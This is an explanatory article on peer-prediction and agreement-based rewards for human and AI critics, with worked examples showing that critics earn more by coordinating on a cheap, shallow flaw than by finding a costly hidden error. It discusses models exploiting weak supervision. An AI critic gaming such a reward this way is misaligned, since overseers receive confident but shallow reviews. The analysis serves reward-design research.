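# When rewards for agreement favour cheap signals over real error-finding

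## What is an agreement-based reward, and what makes a signal cheap?

An agreement-based reward is a payment, or a training reward for an AI model, that depends on how one participant's report relates to other participants' reports on the same item, so it needs no answer key. Researchers have proposed such rewards for product ratings, image labels, student essays and academic peer review, where a right answer does not exist or costs too much to establish. Some of these schemes, called peer prediction, make honest reporting worthwhile as long as the other participants also report honestly.

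The same idea applies to criticism. A critic is a person or an AI model whose task is to find errors in a piece of work. If two critics who have never conferred raise the same objection, they may both have found a real error, or they may both have glanced at the same obvious feature.

Suppose two AI critics review a machine-learning paper that reports a model's accuracy on test data. A mistake in the data pipeline let some test examples into the training set, so the reported accuracy is too high. To find this leak, a critic has to read the code and follow each file from source to result, which takes hours. The paper also lacks a baseline, meaning a comparison with a simple standard method, and anyone who looks at the results table can see that in seconds. Nobody has a list of the paper's actual flaws to check the reviews against. If the reward depends only on agreement, the critics get the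 same reward whether they both report the leak or both report the missing baseline.

### Why pay for agreement at all?

Checking critics against the truth is better than rewarding agreement wherever someone can do it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding unverifiable reports and advised against using them where the truth is available. Checking reports against the truth makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other participants do. Under an agreement-based reward, each participant's best report depends on what the others report, so participants may adopt strategies the designer did not intend.

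Verified errors are scarce. To confirm the leak, a trusted person would have to spend roughly as many hours as the critic was supposed to spend. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) similarly note in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* that seeding a batch of tasks with items whose answers the organiser already knows is expensive, and may be impossible for very subjective tasks. Hiring people to grade the critics doesn't solve the problem either, because the graders also need a reason to work carefully and honestly.

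A flat fee doesn't help either. If careful reading takes any effort and the fee arrives regardless, a critic who cares only about the fee has no reason to read carefully. Careless rating of this kind appeared on the discussion site Slashdot, which gives its users points for rating comments. Its staff noticed ratings coming in faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called it "vote dumping".

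The shortage of trusted verdicts has become more pressing as AI models have improved. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) argued in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that strong supervision for difficult tasks is often unavailable, especially for frontier models, and that models learn to exploit the weak supervision that remains. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a peer-prediction reward. They report that this recovered most of the truthfulness that an earlier, deliberately malicious round of training had destroyed, even when a model with only 0.135 billion parameters computed the reward. This result supports the approach, but their models were answering questions, and a reward that favours honest answers over deceptive ones does not necessarily favour a deep criticism over a shallow one when both are honest.

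### Signals, reports and effort

A critic's signal is what it privately observes about the work. Its report is what it submits, and only the report counts toward the reward. In the simplest models, the signal is a single yes or no. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists the four fixed ways a critic can then turn its signal into a report: pass it on, invert it, always say yes, or always say no.

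Real work contains far more information than a yes or no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) makes this point about essays marked "high" or "low", and finds that schemes that give participants an incentive to report truthfully when signals are yes-or-no generally fail to do so when signals can take any value on a scale. A participant whose impression falls near the border between "high" and "low" may gain by misreporting it. A critic of a research paper is even further from the yes-or-no model, because it may have noticed fifty things and has to choose which to write down.

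Some of those things take more effort to notice than others. Researchers in this area usually assumed that each participant receives one signal per item and knows nothing else about it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Each participant can observe a high-quality signal, which takes a fixed amount of effort, and a low-quality signal, which takes none. The leak is an expensive signal in this sense, and the missing baseline is a cheap one. A critic's gain is its reward minus the effort it spends. For a human reviewer that effort is an afternoon's work, and for an AI critic it is the computation used to read and run code.

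An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. A reward scheme for critics can likewise have both a truthful equilibrium, in which all of them report the signal that takes effort to obtain, and a cheap-signal equilibrium, in which all of them report the cheap signal. A proof that honesty is *an* equilibrium therefore does not show that the critics will be honest.

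### Paying for a match

The simplest agreement-based reward, called output agreement, compares two reports on the same item:

reward to critic A = 1 if A's report equals B's report, and 0 otherwise.

The best-known use of an agreement-based reward is the ESP game, in which two players see the same image, type words independently, and score when they type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than a hundred million images, though some of the labels are rather bland. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of a player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the other player may never have heard of a woodcock.

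Waggoner and Chen went on to prove that the reward works this way in general. Output agreement has an equilibrium in which players report the correct answer according to their *common knowledge*, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on without end. They also showed that no scheme without verification can reliably elicit anything more specific unless its designer assumes something about how the participants' information is related. Every peer-prediction scheme makes some assumption of that kind, which may not hold for critics and should be checked for each scheme.

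In the running example, the missing baseline is close to common knowledge, because each critic can see it and can be fairly sure that the other sees it too. The leak is not common knowledge in this way, so a critic that has spent hours finding it may doubt that the other has done the same. If so, it can expect a higher reward under output agreement for mentioning the baseline instead of the leak.

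### Paying for a prediction

Rewarding reports for matching causes problems even when no cheap signal is available. If an eBay seller has a spotless history, a buyer who has a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for matching gives her a reason to hide what happened. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the solution that gave peer prediction its name. It pays each person according to how well their report *predicts* a peer's report, whether or not the two match.

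It works as follows. Critic A reports. The organiser, who knows how critics' signals tend to go together, uses A's report to work out a probability for each report that B might make. B's report comes in, and A receives the logarithm of the probability that the organiser had assigned to it:

reward to critic A = log Pr(B's report | A's report).

This is the log scoring rule. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the score is never positive. It is close to zero when the organiser thought B's report very likely and far below zero when the organiser thought it very unlikely. The rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster maximises her expected score only by giving her true probabilities.

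Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in an earlier version of the article, worked through a small case. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product makes a favourable impression on 85% of raters, and a bad one on 45%. If one rater has an unfavourable impression, there is still about a 54% chance that the next rater's impression is favourable. Under output agreement, the first rater should therefore lie and report "favourable", because that report is more likely to match.

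Under the log scoring rule, an honest report leads the organiser to predict 54% and 46%, and her expected score is

0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) ≈ −0.69.

If she lies, the organiser takes her for a satisfied customer and predicts 71% and 29%. The true chances haven't moved, so her expected score is

0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) ≈ −0.75.

She expects a higher score from reporting honestly, because lying commits her to a prediction that is more confident than her evidence justifies. The difference is small, but the organiser can enlarge it by multiplying every score by a constant greater than one, which doesn't change which report is best. Scaling the scores this way can also make the reward large enough to compensate her for her effort.

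This argument depends on the organiser knowing how the raters' signals are correlated and on the other rater reporting honestly. If B will write about the baseline whatever the code contains, A's discovery of the leak may not help predict B's report.

Miller and colleagues also saw a weakness that is relevant to cheap signals. A rater may hold a second piece of information that the organiser never asked for but that helps predict the next rater's report, and she will then be tempted to adjust her own report to fit it. They compared her to a "Yes Man", who has his own view of a business plan and also a good idea of what the boss thinks of it. No scoring rule can extract only his own view. They advised asking about several dimensions separately (food, decor and service for a restaurant), chosen so that nothing else the rater notices helps to predict the answers. This is sensible for restaurants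 but much harder for research papers, because nobody can list in advance the ways in which a paper might be wrong.

### Mutual information

Much of the later theory uses a measure called mutual information. In words, it is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(x, y) × log [ Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) × Pr(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if X and Y had nothing to do with each other.

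Kong and Schoenebeck used an example about student essays that makes a convenient small case. Half the essays are good and half are bad, and half are well written and half badly written. Of all essays, 40% are good and well written, 40% are bad and badly written, and the two mixed combinations account for 10% each. If writing had no connection with quality, each combination would account for 25%. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is

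2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

A perfect connection would give 1 bit, the whole uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The essay's length gives 0 bits because it is independent of the essay's quality in this example.

Mutual information between two critics' reports is different from the rate at which they match. If two critics write "more experiments are needed" on every paper, their reports always match, but their mutual information is zero because anyone could have predicted the second report without seeing the first. Rewarding mutual information therefore improves on rewarding output agreement, since critics gain nothing from fixed boilerplate. But if two critics write "no baseline" on exactly those papers that have no baseline, each report helps predict the other, and the mutual information between them can be high.

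The log scoring rule and mutual information are closely related. Qiu and colleagues rewarded each answer by the log-probability of a peer's answer given that answer, minus the log-probability of the peer's answer without it. If the probabilities are right, the average of this reward over many items is the mutual information between the two answers. By a standard result, the data processing inequality, distorting or blurring a signal can never raise its mutual information with somebody else's report, so a critic with only one signal cannot gain by misreporting it. But the inequality does not cover a critic who puts that signal aside and reports a different one, with its own pattern of agreement among critics. A shared shortcut can therefore earn a higher reward than finding the error.

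### Three kinds of cheap signal

Some cheap signals, such as length and formatting, are irrelevant to whether the work is correct. For simplicity, Gao and colleagues analysed an extreme version that takes no effort to observe, is unrelated to true quality, and looks exactly the same to every participant. The last property makes the signal useful for coordination, because people can agree that an essay is ten pages long even when they disagree about whether it is good. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) raises the same concern about scientific reviewing, where reviewers could coordinate on a paper's length and topic.

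Other cheap signals, such as grammar and sample size, correlate with quality but don't establish it. Small studies mislead more often than large ones, for example, but a particular small study may be right. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, mentioned reviewers who judge a paper mainly by the storytelling in its introduction. Such shortcuts are tempting because they carry some information, but they fail systematically. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, a top student hands in an essay with impeccable prose and large conceptual errors. Graders who check only the student's name and the grammar all make the same mistake, so they agree with each other.

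The missing baseline belongs to neither group. It really is missing, the authors really ought to have included it, and a critic who points this out is correct. It is a valid but shallow criticism. The model that Lu and colleagues used fits it well. They treated the low-effort signal as a *part* of the high-effort one, so that a careful reviewer sees everything a hasty reviewer sees, and more besides. (The borders between these groups are not sharp. A small sample may be only a warning sign in one paper and a fatal flaw in another.)

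Valid but shallow criticisms are the hardest to penalise. An organiser can rule out comments on length, since nobody would defend length as evidence of error. Occasional checks of the verdicts will expose correlated shortcuts. In the essay example, a grader who judged quality by the writing alone would be wrong about one essay in five. But a critic who reports only missing baselines, and is always right about them, passes every such check. Penalising that comment would also penalise the careful critic, who noticed the missing baseline before finding the leak and was right to mention it.

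The two critics' reports differ only in what the hasty one left out, and a reward can reflect that difference only if someone else has found the omitted flaw. Some papers also have no leak. If a critic spends hours on the code of one of these papers and finds nothing wrong, their report will match that of a critic who spent ten seconds on the results table. Both will report only that the paper has no baseline.

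## What do the mechanisms built to elicit effort guarantee?

The log scoring rule makes honesty an equilibrium, but it has another equilibrium in which nobody looks at the item. Take again the product that impresses 85% of raters if it is good and 45% if it is bad. Two honest raters each expect a score of about −0.63, averaged over favourable and unfavourable impressions. Suppose instead that both write "favourable" without trying the product. The organiser gives the next report a 71% chance of being favourable. Because it always is, each rater gets a higher score, ln(0.71) ≈ −0.34, and neither can gain by switching alone.

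*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) recounts a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings about schemes with two raters, one item and a yes-or-no answer. Every such scheme that asks only for the answer and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Most later work avoided this problem by using several items.

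### Subtracting the agreement that costs nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, started from a difference between product ratings and commissioned judgements. Buyers form an opinion of a product anyway, but someone hired to grade essays or screen images has to work to form one, so the payment must motivate effort as well as honesty. In their model, every item is either good or bad. A rater who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss, and one who makes the effort is right more than half the time.

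Applied to criticism, the scheme runs as follows. Two critics each review a batch of papers and call each paper "flawed" or "sound". The batches have at least one paper in common. On that shared paper, the organiser gives each critic 1 point if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. The organiser then compares A's verdicts on some other papers with B's verdicts on papers different from those, and subtracts the rate at which they match:

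reward to critic A = (1 if A and B agree on the shared paper, 0 otherwise) − (rate of matches between A's and B's verdicts on different papers).

When critics' verdicts on two unrelated papers match, the content of the papers cannot explain the match, so the subtracted term estimates how often the critics would agree regardless of what the papers contain.

A small example from Shnayder and colleagues applies here. Critic A reviews papers 1 and 2, and critic B reviews papers 2, 3 and 4. Both call paper 2 flawed, which earns 1 point. A calls paper 1 sound, while B calls paper 3 sound and paper 4 flawed. A's verdict on paper 1 matches one of B's two other verdicts, so the organiser subtracts 0.5 and each critic receives 0.5. If both critics instead call every paper flawed, they agree on paper 2, but their other verdicts also all match, so each receives 1 − 1 = 0. Critics who toss coins also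 earn zero on average, even if the coins are biased to match the true share of flawed papers. A critic who always writes "sound" while the other one works earns zero on average too.

Critics who do the work honestly can expect to earn more than zero. Suppose half of all papers are flawed and a critic who does the work is right 80% of the time. Two such critics agree on a shared paper when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On different papers they agree half the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives each critic an expected score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points.

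That figure depends heavily on how common flaws are. If only 5% of papers have a leak, two critics of the same accuracy agree on about 65% of unrelated papers because both mostly write "sound", and the expected reward drops to about 0.034. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that as one verdict becomes certain in advance, the expected payment for honest work goes to zero. So the scheme pays least for looking for rare errors, which are often the ones an organiser most wants found.

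Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium under this reward, and that no other equilibrium gives any critic a higher reward, provided that critics cannot tell the items apart before working on them. In one other equilibrium with equal rewards, everyone does the work and then reports the opposite of what they found, but critics have no reason to coordinate on that.

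It also remains an equilibrium for nobody to work. If everyone else tosses coins, a critic who works hard matches them only by chance and earns nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this equilibrium by mixing in some trusted raters who always work and report honestly. Any share of them is enough, however small, and the organiser need not know who they are, but a smaller share requires a larger reward. If 1% of comparisons are with a trusted rater, a lone hard worker in the example expects 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018 points, so a point has to be worth a hundred times as much to make working worthwhile as it would if everyone worked.

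### More than two answers

Critics usually have more to say than "flawed" or "sound". If they can also grade a flaw as minor or serious, two critics will often agree that something is wrong but disagree about the grade. Rewarding only exact matches then gives them a reason to stop distinguishing minor flaws from serious ones.

Shnayder and colleagues analyse this with a table that holds, for each pair of impressions, how much more often the pair occurs than chance would produce:

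Δ(i, j) = Pr(A sees i and B sees j) − Pr(A sees i) × Pr(B sees j).

Here is an invented example in which 40% of papers look sound to a critic, 30% look slightly flawed and 30% seriously flawed.

| | B sees: sound | B sees: minor | B sees: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees: sound | +0.14 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| A sees: minor | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| A sees: serious | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

The Dasgupta-Ghosh reward counts only exact matches, so honest critics expect the sum of the diagonal, 0.14 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.24. If both critics instead write "serious" whenever they see a minor flaw, their reports also match in the two cells worth +0.02 each, and their expected reward rises to 0.28.

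Exact matching is safe only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from a peer. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more.

The remedy, Correlated Agreement, keeps the subtraction but changes what counts as agreement. Two reports now agree whenever their cell in the table is positive, so "minor" agrees with "serious". Honest critics score the sum of all the positive cells, which is 0.28. No other way of reporting can score higher, because a strategy only determines which cells are counted, and honest reporting already counts every positive cell and no negative one. A critic who always gives the same answer scores zero, because that strategy counts whole columns of the table and each column sums to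 zero.

This is the guarantee that Shnayder and colleagues call *informed truthfulness*. It has two parts:

- no combination of reporting strategies gives a higher expected payment than everyone reporting honestly;
- honest reporting pays strictly more than any combination in which at least one critic's reports don't depend on what that critic saw.

The first part allows ties. In the example, critics who call every minor flaw serious earn 0.28, the same as honest critics. A stricter property, strong truthfulness, rules out all ties except with relabelled answers, but Correlated Agreement achieves it in only about half of the online-course questions. Shnayder and colleagues also proved that for some patterns of impressions, no scheme built on this subtraction can achieve it. They argue that informed truthfulness is enough in practice, because a critic who has already done the work has no reason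 to misreport if misreporting gains nothing. That seems fair for small distortions of grade, but it is less reassuring if the organiser needs to know which of two related flaws a critic found.

The organiser also has to know which cells are positive. Shnayder and colleagues show how to estimate this from the reports themselves, by splitting the items in half and using the pattern in each half to score the other. The number of items their proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from three answers to fifty multiplies it by about 4,600. This is an upper bound, so fewer items may be enough, but research criticism has far more than fifty possible objections, and there are rarely thousands of comparable papers.

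### Setting the reward against the cost of effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh scale up all rewards to make up for the effort, and an organiser can do the same with the log scoring rule. If a critic needs $9 to make up for the effort of checking a paper and honest work earns 0.18 points, a point must be worth more than $50. If only 5% of papers have leaks, honest work earns fewer points, so a point must be worth more than about $263.

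Such rewards can be negative on a given paper, and few reviewers would agree to pay a fine for disagreeing with a colleague. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment so that none is negative. In the $50 example, a critic who does nothing then receives an average of $50 per paper and one who works receives $59, so only $9 of the $59 depends on effort.

*Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) studies what an organiser can do when fines are allowed. Participants rank two objects, effort is costly, and the organiser pays for agreement and may charge for disagreement. Suppose a critic who works matches 68% of the time. With a payment of $25 for a match and a fine of $25 for a mismatch, a coin-tosser earns nothing on average and the working critic earns (0.68 − 0.32) × $25 = $9. Without fines, the organiser would have to offer $50 for a match to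 create the same $9 difference, and would pay the working critic $34 on average. The distinction hardly matters for an AI critic in training, because a negative training reward costs the developer nothing.

Fines for disagreement don't discourage blind agreement, however. Two critics who always write "flawed" never disagree and so never pay one.

Organisers also rarely know what effort costs workers. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) derived the best reward level for output agreement when costs differ between workers and the organiser knows how they vary. For an organiser who does not know, it proposed a way to learn that level over successive rounds, which required workers to state their costs. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) dropped that requirement and replaced output agreement with the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward. In its model, a worker makes the effort on a task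 only if the cost falls below a threshold, which rises with the reward. The organiser tries different reward levels and needs to know how accurate the answers are at each.

Without an answer key, the organiser infers accuracy from the rate at which workers' answers match. If two workers are each right with probability p and err independently, the match rate is m = p² + (1 − p)², so

p = 1/2 + √(2m − 1) / 2.

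A match rate of 0.68 implies an accuracy of 0.8. To stop workers from pushing the price up by feigning reluctance, Liu and Chen split them into two groups and set each group's reward using only the other group's answers. They proved that the organiser's average loss per round from imperfect prices shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

How often critics match indicates their accuracy only if their errors are independent. Critics who all use the same shortcut might match 95% of the time, and the formula would then give their accuracy as 97%, whatever it really was.

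Another way to avoid fines is a tournament, in which critics compete for a fixed prize. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) works out the condition for two reviewers of the same item. Let B be the prize, κ the extra cost of careful work, and Δp the amount by which careful work raises a reviewer's chance of winning. Careful work is worthwhile if

B × Δp ≥ κ.

If careful work raises the chance of winning from 50% to 65%, a reviewer whose effort costs $9 needs a prize of at least $60.

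*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) explicitly separates performance measurement, which turns reports into noisy scores, from the payment function, which turns scores into money. This distinction is useful for all these schemes. The paper uses tournaments to keep payments non-negative while limiting the organiser's budget, and it lets effort vary continuously. But a tournament changes only the payment function, so if scores rise when critics agree on something obvious, the prize goes to the critics who do that best.

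Tournaments also complicate the guarantees about honesty. The results of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues concern a critic's *average* score, and they also apply to payments that are proportional to the score. A prize for the top score is not proportional, so a critic may prefer a risky report with a lower average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) seeks a stronger form of truthfulness that does not depend on averages, and to get it, focuses mainly on schemes with relatively simple scores.

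### When reviewers compete with the people they review

In some settings, the only available reward is the success of one's own work. Many computer-science conferences, for example, now require people who submit papers to review others. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026) study this setting, which they call peer selection, in *PeerBTS*. Earlier designs focused on stopping reviewers from marking down their rivals, and ensured that a reviewer's evaluations could not affect the outcome of her own submission.

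Lyon and colleagues proved that no design can both remove every temptation to lie and reward effort if it collects only evaluations. Suppose a reviewer cares only about getting her own paper selected. If some evaluation improved her chances, she would submit it whether or not she believed it. To prevent this, the design must give her the same chance whatever she writes. A random review then serves her as well as a careful one and takes less time.

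The proof applies only when honesty is the best choice whatever the other reviews turn out to be. Dasgupta and Ghosh require only that honesty be best on average, given what a critic expects other honest critics to report. Under that weaker standard, their scheme rewards effort using evaluations alone, as long as each critic evaluates several items. PeerBTS itself meets only the weaker standard.

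PeerBTS adds a prediction to each review. The reviewer approves or rejects a proposal and also predicts what share of its reviewers will approve it. Most places go to the proposals that reviewers favour. The organiser sets aside a few for a lottery among the reviewers, in which a better score for reports and predictions gives a better chance of winning. If 20% of reviewers approve a proposal, predicting 20% gives an expected score of 0.84 for the prediction, while predicting 50% gives 0.75. If a reviewer wins a place both ways, the duplicate place stays empty, because passing it to the next reviewer in line would reopen a way to gain by misreporting.

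Lyon and colleagues criticise older schemes that reward a reviewer for coming close to the average review. Like output agreement, these schemes give her a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that others may miss. Their own lottery partly shares this problem. They concede that its incentives are "fundamentally incentives to follow the pack", because if the other reviewers follow some rule other than honesty, a reviewer does best to follow it too. They defend the lottery by arguing that even following the pack takes some effort, and that a reviewer who has read a paper to predict its reception can then write a good review.

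That defence works only if predicting the reception requires a careful reading, and their pilot gives some reason to doubt that it does. At a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers, each reviewer looked at six randomly assigned papers during the bidding stage, wrote a very short assessment of each paper's fit, and predicted its average final score. The predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale, and 89.5% of reviewers had an average error below one point. Lyon and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers can predict well enough for a scheme to reward them for it. But these reviewers had written only brief first impressions, and the pilot did not measure their effort. If a first impression was enough for a good prediction, rewarding good predictions does not ensure a careful reading. An error of 0.69 is also hard to judge without knowing how well a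 reviewer would have done by predicting the same middling score for every paper.

The incentive was also weak in simulations. Even at settings chosen to separate good predictors from poor ones, the gap in their lottery shares was only about 0.2. The overall quality of the selected group also fell as more places went to the lottery. Lyon and colleagues recommend reserving only a few places for the lottery.

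### The assumptions behind the guarantees

As intended, the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward and Correlated Agreement give critics a positive average reward for examining the work and reporting honestly, but nothing on average for reporting without looking. The proofs for both mechanisms share several assumptions, none of which fits research critique well.

Effort in these models is usually all or nothing, whereas a real critic can spend ten seconds, an hour or a week on a paper, and even a ten-second judgement is right more often than a coin toss. This assumption is the easiest to relax. Dasgupta and Ghosh extend their result to effort that varies continuously, if accuracy and cost both rise in proportion to it, and Liu and Chen allow a worker who makes little effort to be right more than half the time. But in both models a lazy critic sees a noisier version of what a diligent critic sees, and neither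 model includes a critic who clearly sees something else.

These mechanisms assume that items are interchangeable before anyone works on them, but papers are not. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that if raters can tell which items are hard, they have an incentive to shirk on those and work on the easy ones. A critic can often see at a glance that one paper comes with a short script and another with 40,000 lines of code. Later designs let critics answer several types of question about the same item, but someone still has to write the questions beforehand. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues observe in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* that most earlier work also assumes interchangeable critics. Reviewers differ in taste, judgement and reliability, and a statistician and an engineer will notice different things in the same paper.

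The critics must also have nothing else to coordinate on. Dasgupta and Ghosh keep each rater's partner secret, which is reasonable protection against an explicit agreement between strangers but does much less against critics who don't need to confer. Two copies of the same AI model, given the same paper and instructions, are likely to flag the same things first.

For research critique, the most important assumption is that each critic receives one signal per item. The theorems compare honesty only with other ways of reporting that signal, whereas a critic of the leaky paper can choose between looking for the leak and noting the missing baseline. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this gap, citing Gao and colleagues' warning that coordinating on an unintended source of information may earn more than honesty. The subtraction cannot solve this problem, because it removes only agreement that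 would occur on any pair of papers, and agreement about which papers lack a baseline depends on the papers being compared.

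## Why can a shared shortcut pay more than finding the error?

A worked example with hypothetical numbers shows that the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward can be much higher for using a shared shortcut than for finding the error.

Suppose half of the papers in a large batch contain a data leak. A critic who reads the code correctly judges whether a paper has a leak 80% of the time. Half of the papers lack a baseline, and a critic who glances at the results table correctly judges whether the baseline is missing 98% of the time. Authors who are careless about one thing are often careless about another, so the two faults are slightly correlated, with 60% of papers having both or neither. Critics' mistakes are independent. Each critic writes "flawed" or "sound", and the organiser wants the verdict to be about the leak.

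Two critics who both read the code agree 68% of the time and earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points each, as before. Now suppose both ignore the code and write "flawed" whenever they see no baseline. They agree when both have read the table correctly or both have misread it:

0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.961.

On two different papers they still agree half the time, so each earns about 0.46.

If one critic reads the code and the other goes by the baseline, they agree much less often. The baseline verdict happens to be right about the leak on 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 59.6% of papers. The two verdicts then match with probability 0.8 × 0.596 + 0.2 × 0.404 ≈ 0.558, which leaves about 0.058 points for each critic. Before subtracting the cost of effort, a critic can therefore expect these rewards:

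| | Peer reads the code | Peer goes by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reads the code | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| Critic goes by the baseline | 0.058 | 0.46 |

A critic whose peer reads the code gains about 0.12 points by reading it too, so honest work by both is an equilibrium as long as the effort penalty is smaller than that. If the peer goes by the baseline, a critic would lose about 0.40 points, plus the effort penalty, by reading the code and reporting what it shows. Both going by the baseline is therefore also an equilibrium, and its reward is about two and a half times that of honest work even with no effort penalty.

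Meanwhile, the organiser gets verdicts that are right about the leak 60% of the time instead of 80%, although the critics now agree 96% of the time instead of 68%.

Kong and Schoenebeck point out that this kind of reward can lead even an expert who easily gets the signal that usually takes more effort to stay silent, if she believes the non-experts will disagree with her. In the example, such an expert would be a critic who already knows about the leak. She still earns 0.40 points more by keeping quiet about it when her peers go by the baseline.

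Changing the formula for agreement doesn't necessarily help. Two verdicts based on reading the code have about 0.10 bits of mutual information, while two based on the baseline have about 0.76 bits, so a reward for mutual information also favours the shortcut. Asking a separate question, "Is there a leak?", doesn't help either, because critics can also answer that by looking at the results table. If they all write "yes" whenever the baseline is missing, they earn 0.46 points for those answers.

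### How many critics have to take the shortcut?

Most groups of critics will contain some who read the code and some who don't. Let q be the share of peers who go by the baseline, and let c be the cost of reading the code, measured in points. If the organiser pairs critics at random, a critic can expect

reading the code: 0.18 × (1 − q) + 0.058 × q − c

going by the baseline: 0.058 × (1 − q) + 0.461 × q.

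The two are equal when

q = (0.122 − c) / 0.526.

If reading the code takes no effort, a critic does better by taking the shortcut once more than about 23% of its peers take it. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, this threshold falls to about 14%. If it is equivalent to losing more than 0.122 points, the honest equilibrium disappears, and a critic would take the shortcut even if everyone else read the code.

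Paying more per point helps only up to a limit. The critic in the earlier example needs $9 to make up for the effort of checking a paper. Without a shortcut, honest work was an equilibrium only if a point was worth more than $50. The shortcut raises that threshold to about $74, because even a critic who takes it alone earns something. At $180 a point, the $9 of effort amounts to 0.05 points and the tipping point is 14%. However much the organiser pays, the tipping point never rises above 23%, because a larger payment per point also makes the shortcut more lucrative.

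The tipping point is much lower when leaks are rare. Suppose only 5% of papers have a leak and, for simplicity, that leaks and missing baselines are unrelated. Two critics who read the code then earn only 0.034 points each, while two who judge by whether a baseline is missing still earn 0.46. Even if reading the code took no effort, the shortcut would be the better choice once 7% of peers took it.

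When a critic's peers are honest, a shortcut that carries some real information is more tempting than one that carries none, because it already matches some of the peers' verdicts. In the original example, the effort of reading the code is equivalent to losing 0.05 points. If the two faults matched on more than about 73% of papers instead of 60%, the baseline would predict diligent critics' verdicts so well that reading the code would no longer be worth that effort.

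### Why can't a better formula rule this out?

Gao and colleagues proved that the problem is not specific to one scheme. They considered rewards computed only from critics' reports, and called a mechanism *universal* if it works for any number of critics from three upwards and the organiser can run it without knowing the joint distribution of the expensive signals (how common flaws are, how accurate critics are and how their mistakes are correlated). Output agreement and Shnayder and colleagues' extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme are both universal. Miller and colleagues' log scoring rule is not, because the organiser needs the distribution to compute the predictions.

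Their theorems concern critics with access to at least two signals. The mechanism can elicit each one, meaning that honestly reporting it would be an equilibrium if critics had no other signal. The organiser wants one of these signals and regards the others as low-quality.

Theorem 1 states that for every universal mechanism, there is some situation of this kind in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant. To prove it, suppose there are two patterns of correlation between critics' observations, and honest reporting pays every critic at least as much under the strong pattern as under the weak one, and pays some critics more. The mechanism doesn't tie either pattern to the code or the results table, so for some papers, observations about leaks could follow the weak pattern and observations about baselines the strong one. Critics of those papers who report the baseline then earn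 at least as much as honest critics, and some earn more. If no two patterns compare in this way, reporting the leak cannot dominate reporting the baseline, so the theorem holds immediately.

The same reports could come from a different project whose organiser wanted to know which papers lacked a baseline. That organiser would be right to award 0.46 points for them. A formula that uses only the reports has to award the same number of points in both projects.

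Theorem 2 also assumes that the expensive signal takes effort to observe and the cheap one takes none. For every universal mechanism, there is then a situation in which the truthful equilibrium is Pareto *dominated*, meaning every critic would be better off if all of them took the shortcut. The proof gives both signals the same pattern. For example, critics might judge both the leak and a cheap feature correctly 80% of the time, with each present in half of the papers and the two unrelated. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward, critics then earn 0.18 points in either equilibrium, but the honest ones also have to spend effort. So a cheap signal can dominate even if critics agree on it no more often than on the expensive one.

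In practice, evaluators will often agree more closely on the cheap signal than on the expensive one. In a later summary of this work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) modelled the cheap signal more realistically, as somewhat correlated with quality and more similar across evaluators than the expensive signal. They also argued that students in a large class could arrive at similar estimates by combining several superficial features, even if they didn't all settle on the same one. This is plausible, especially for critics with similar training, but they offered it as an argument, not a finding.

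Designers have continued to strengthen the guarantees for critics with a single signal. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls work on cheap signals "interesting, but orthogonal" to its own.

### The limits of the two theorems

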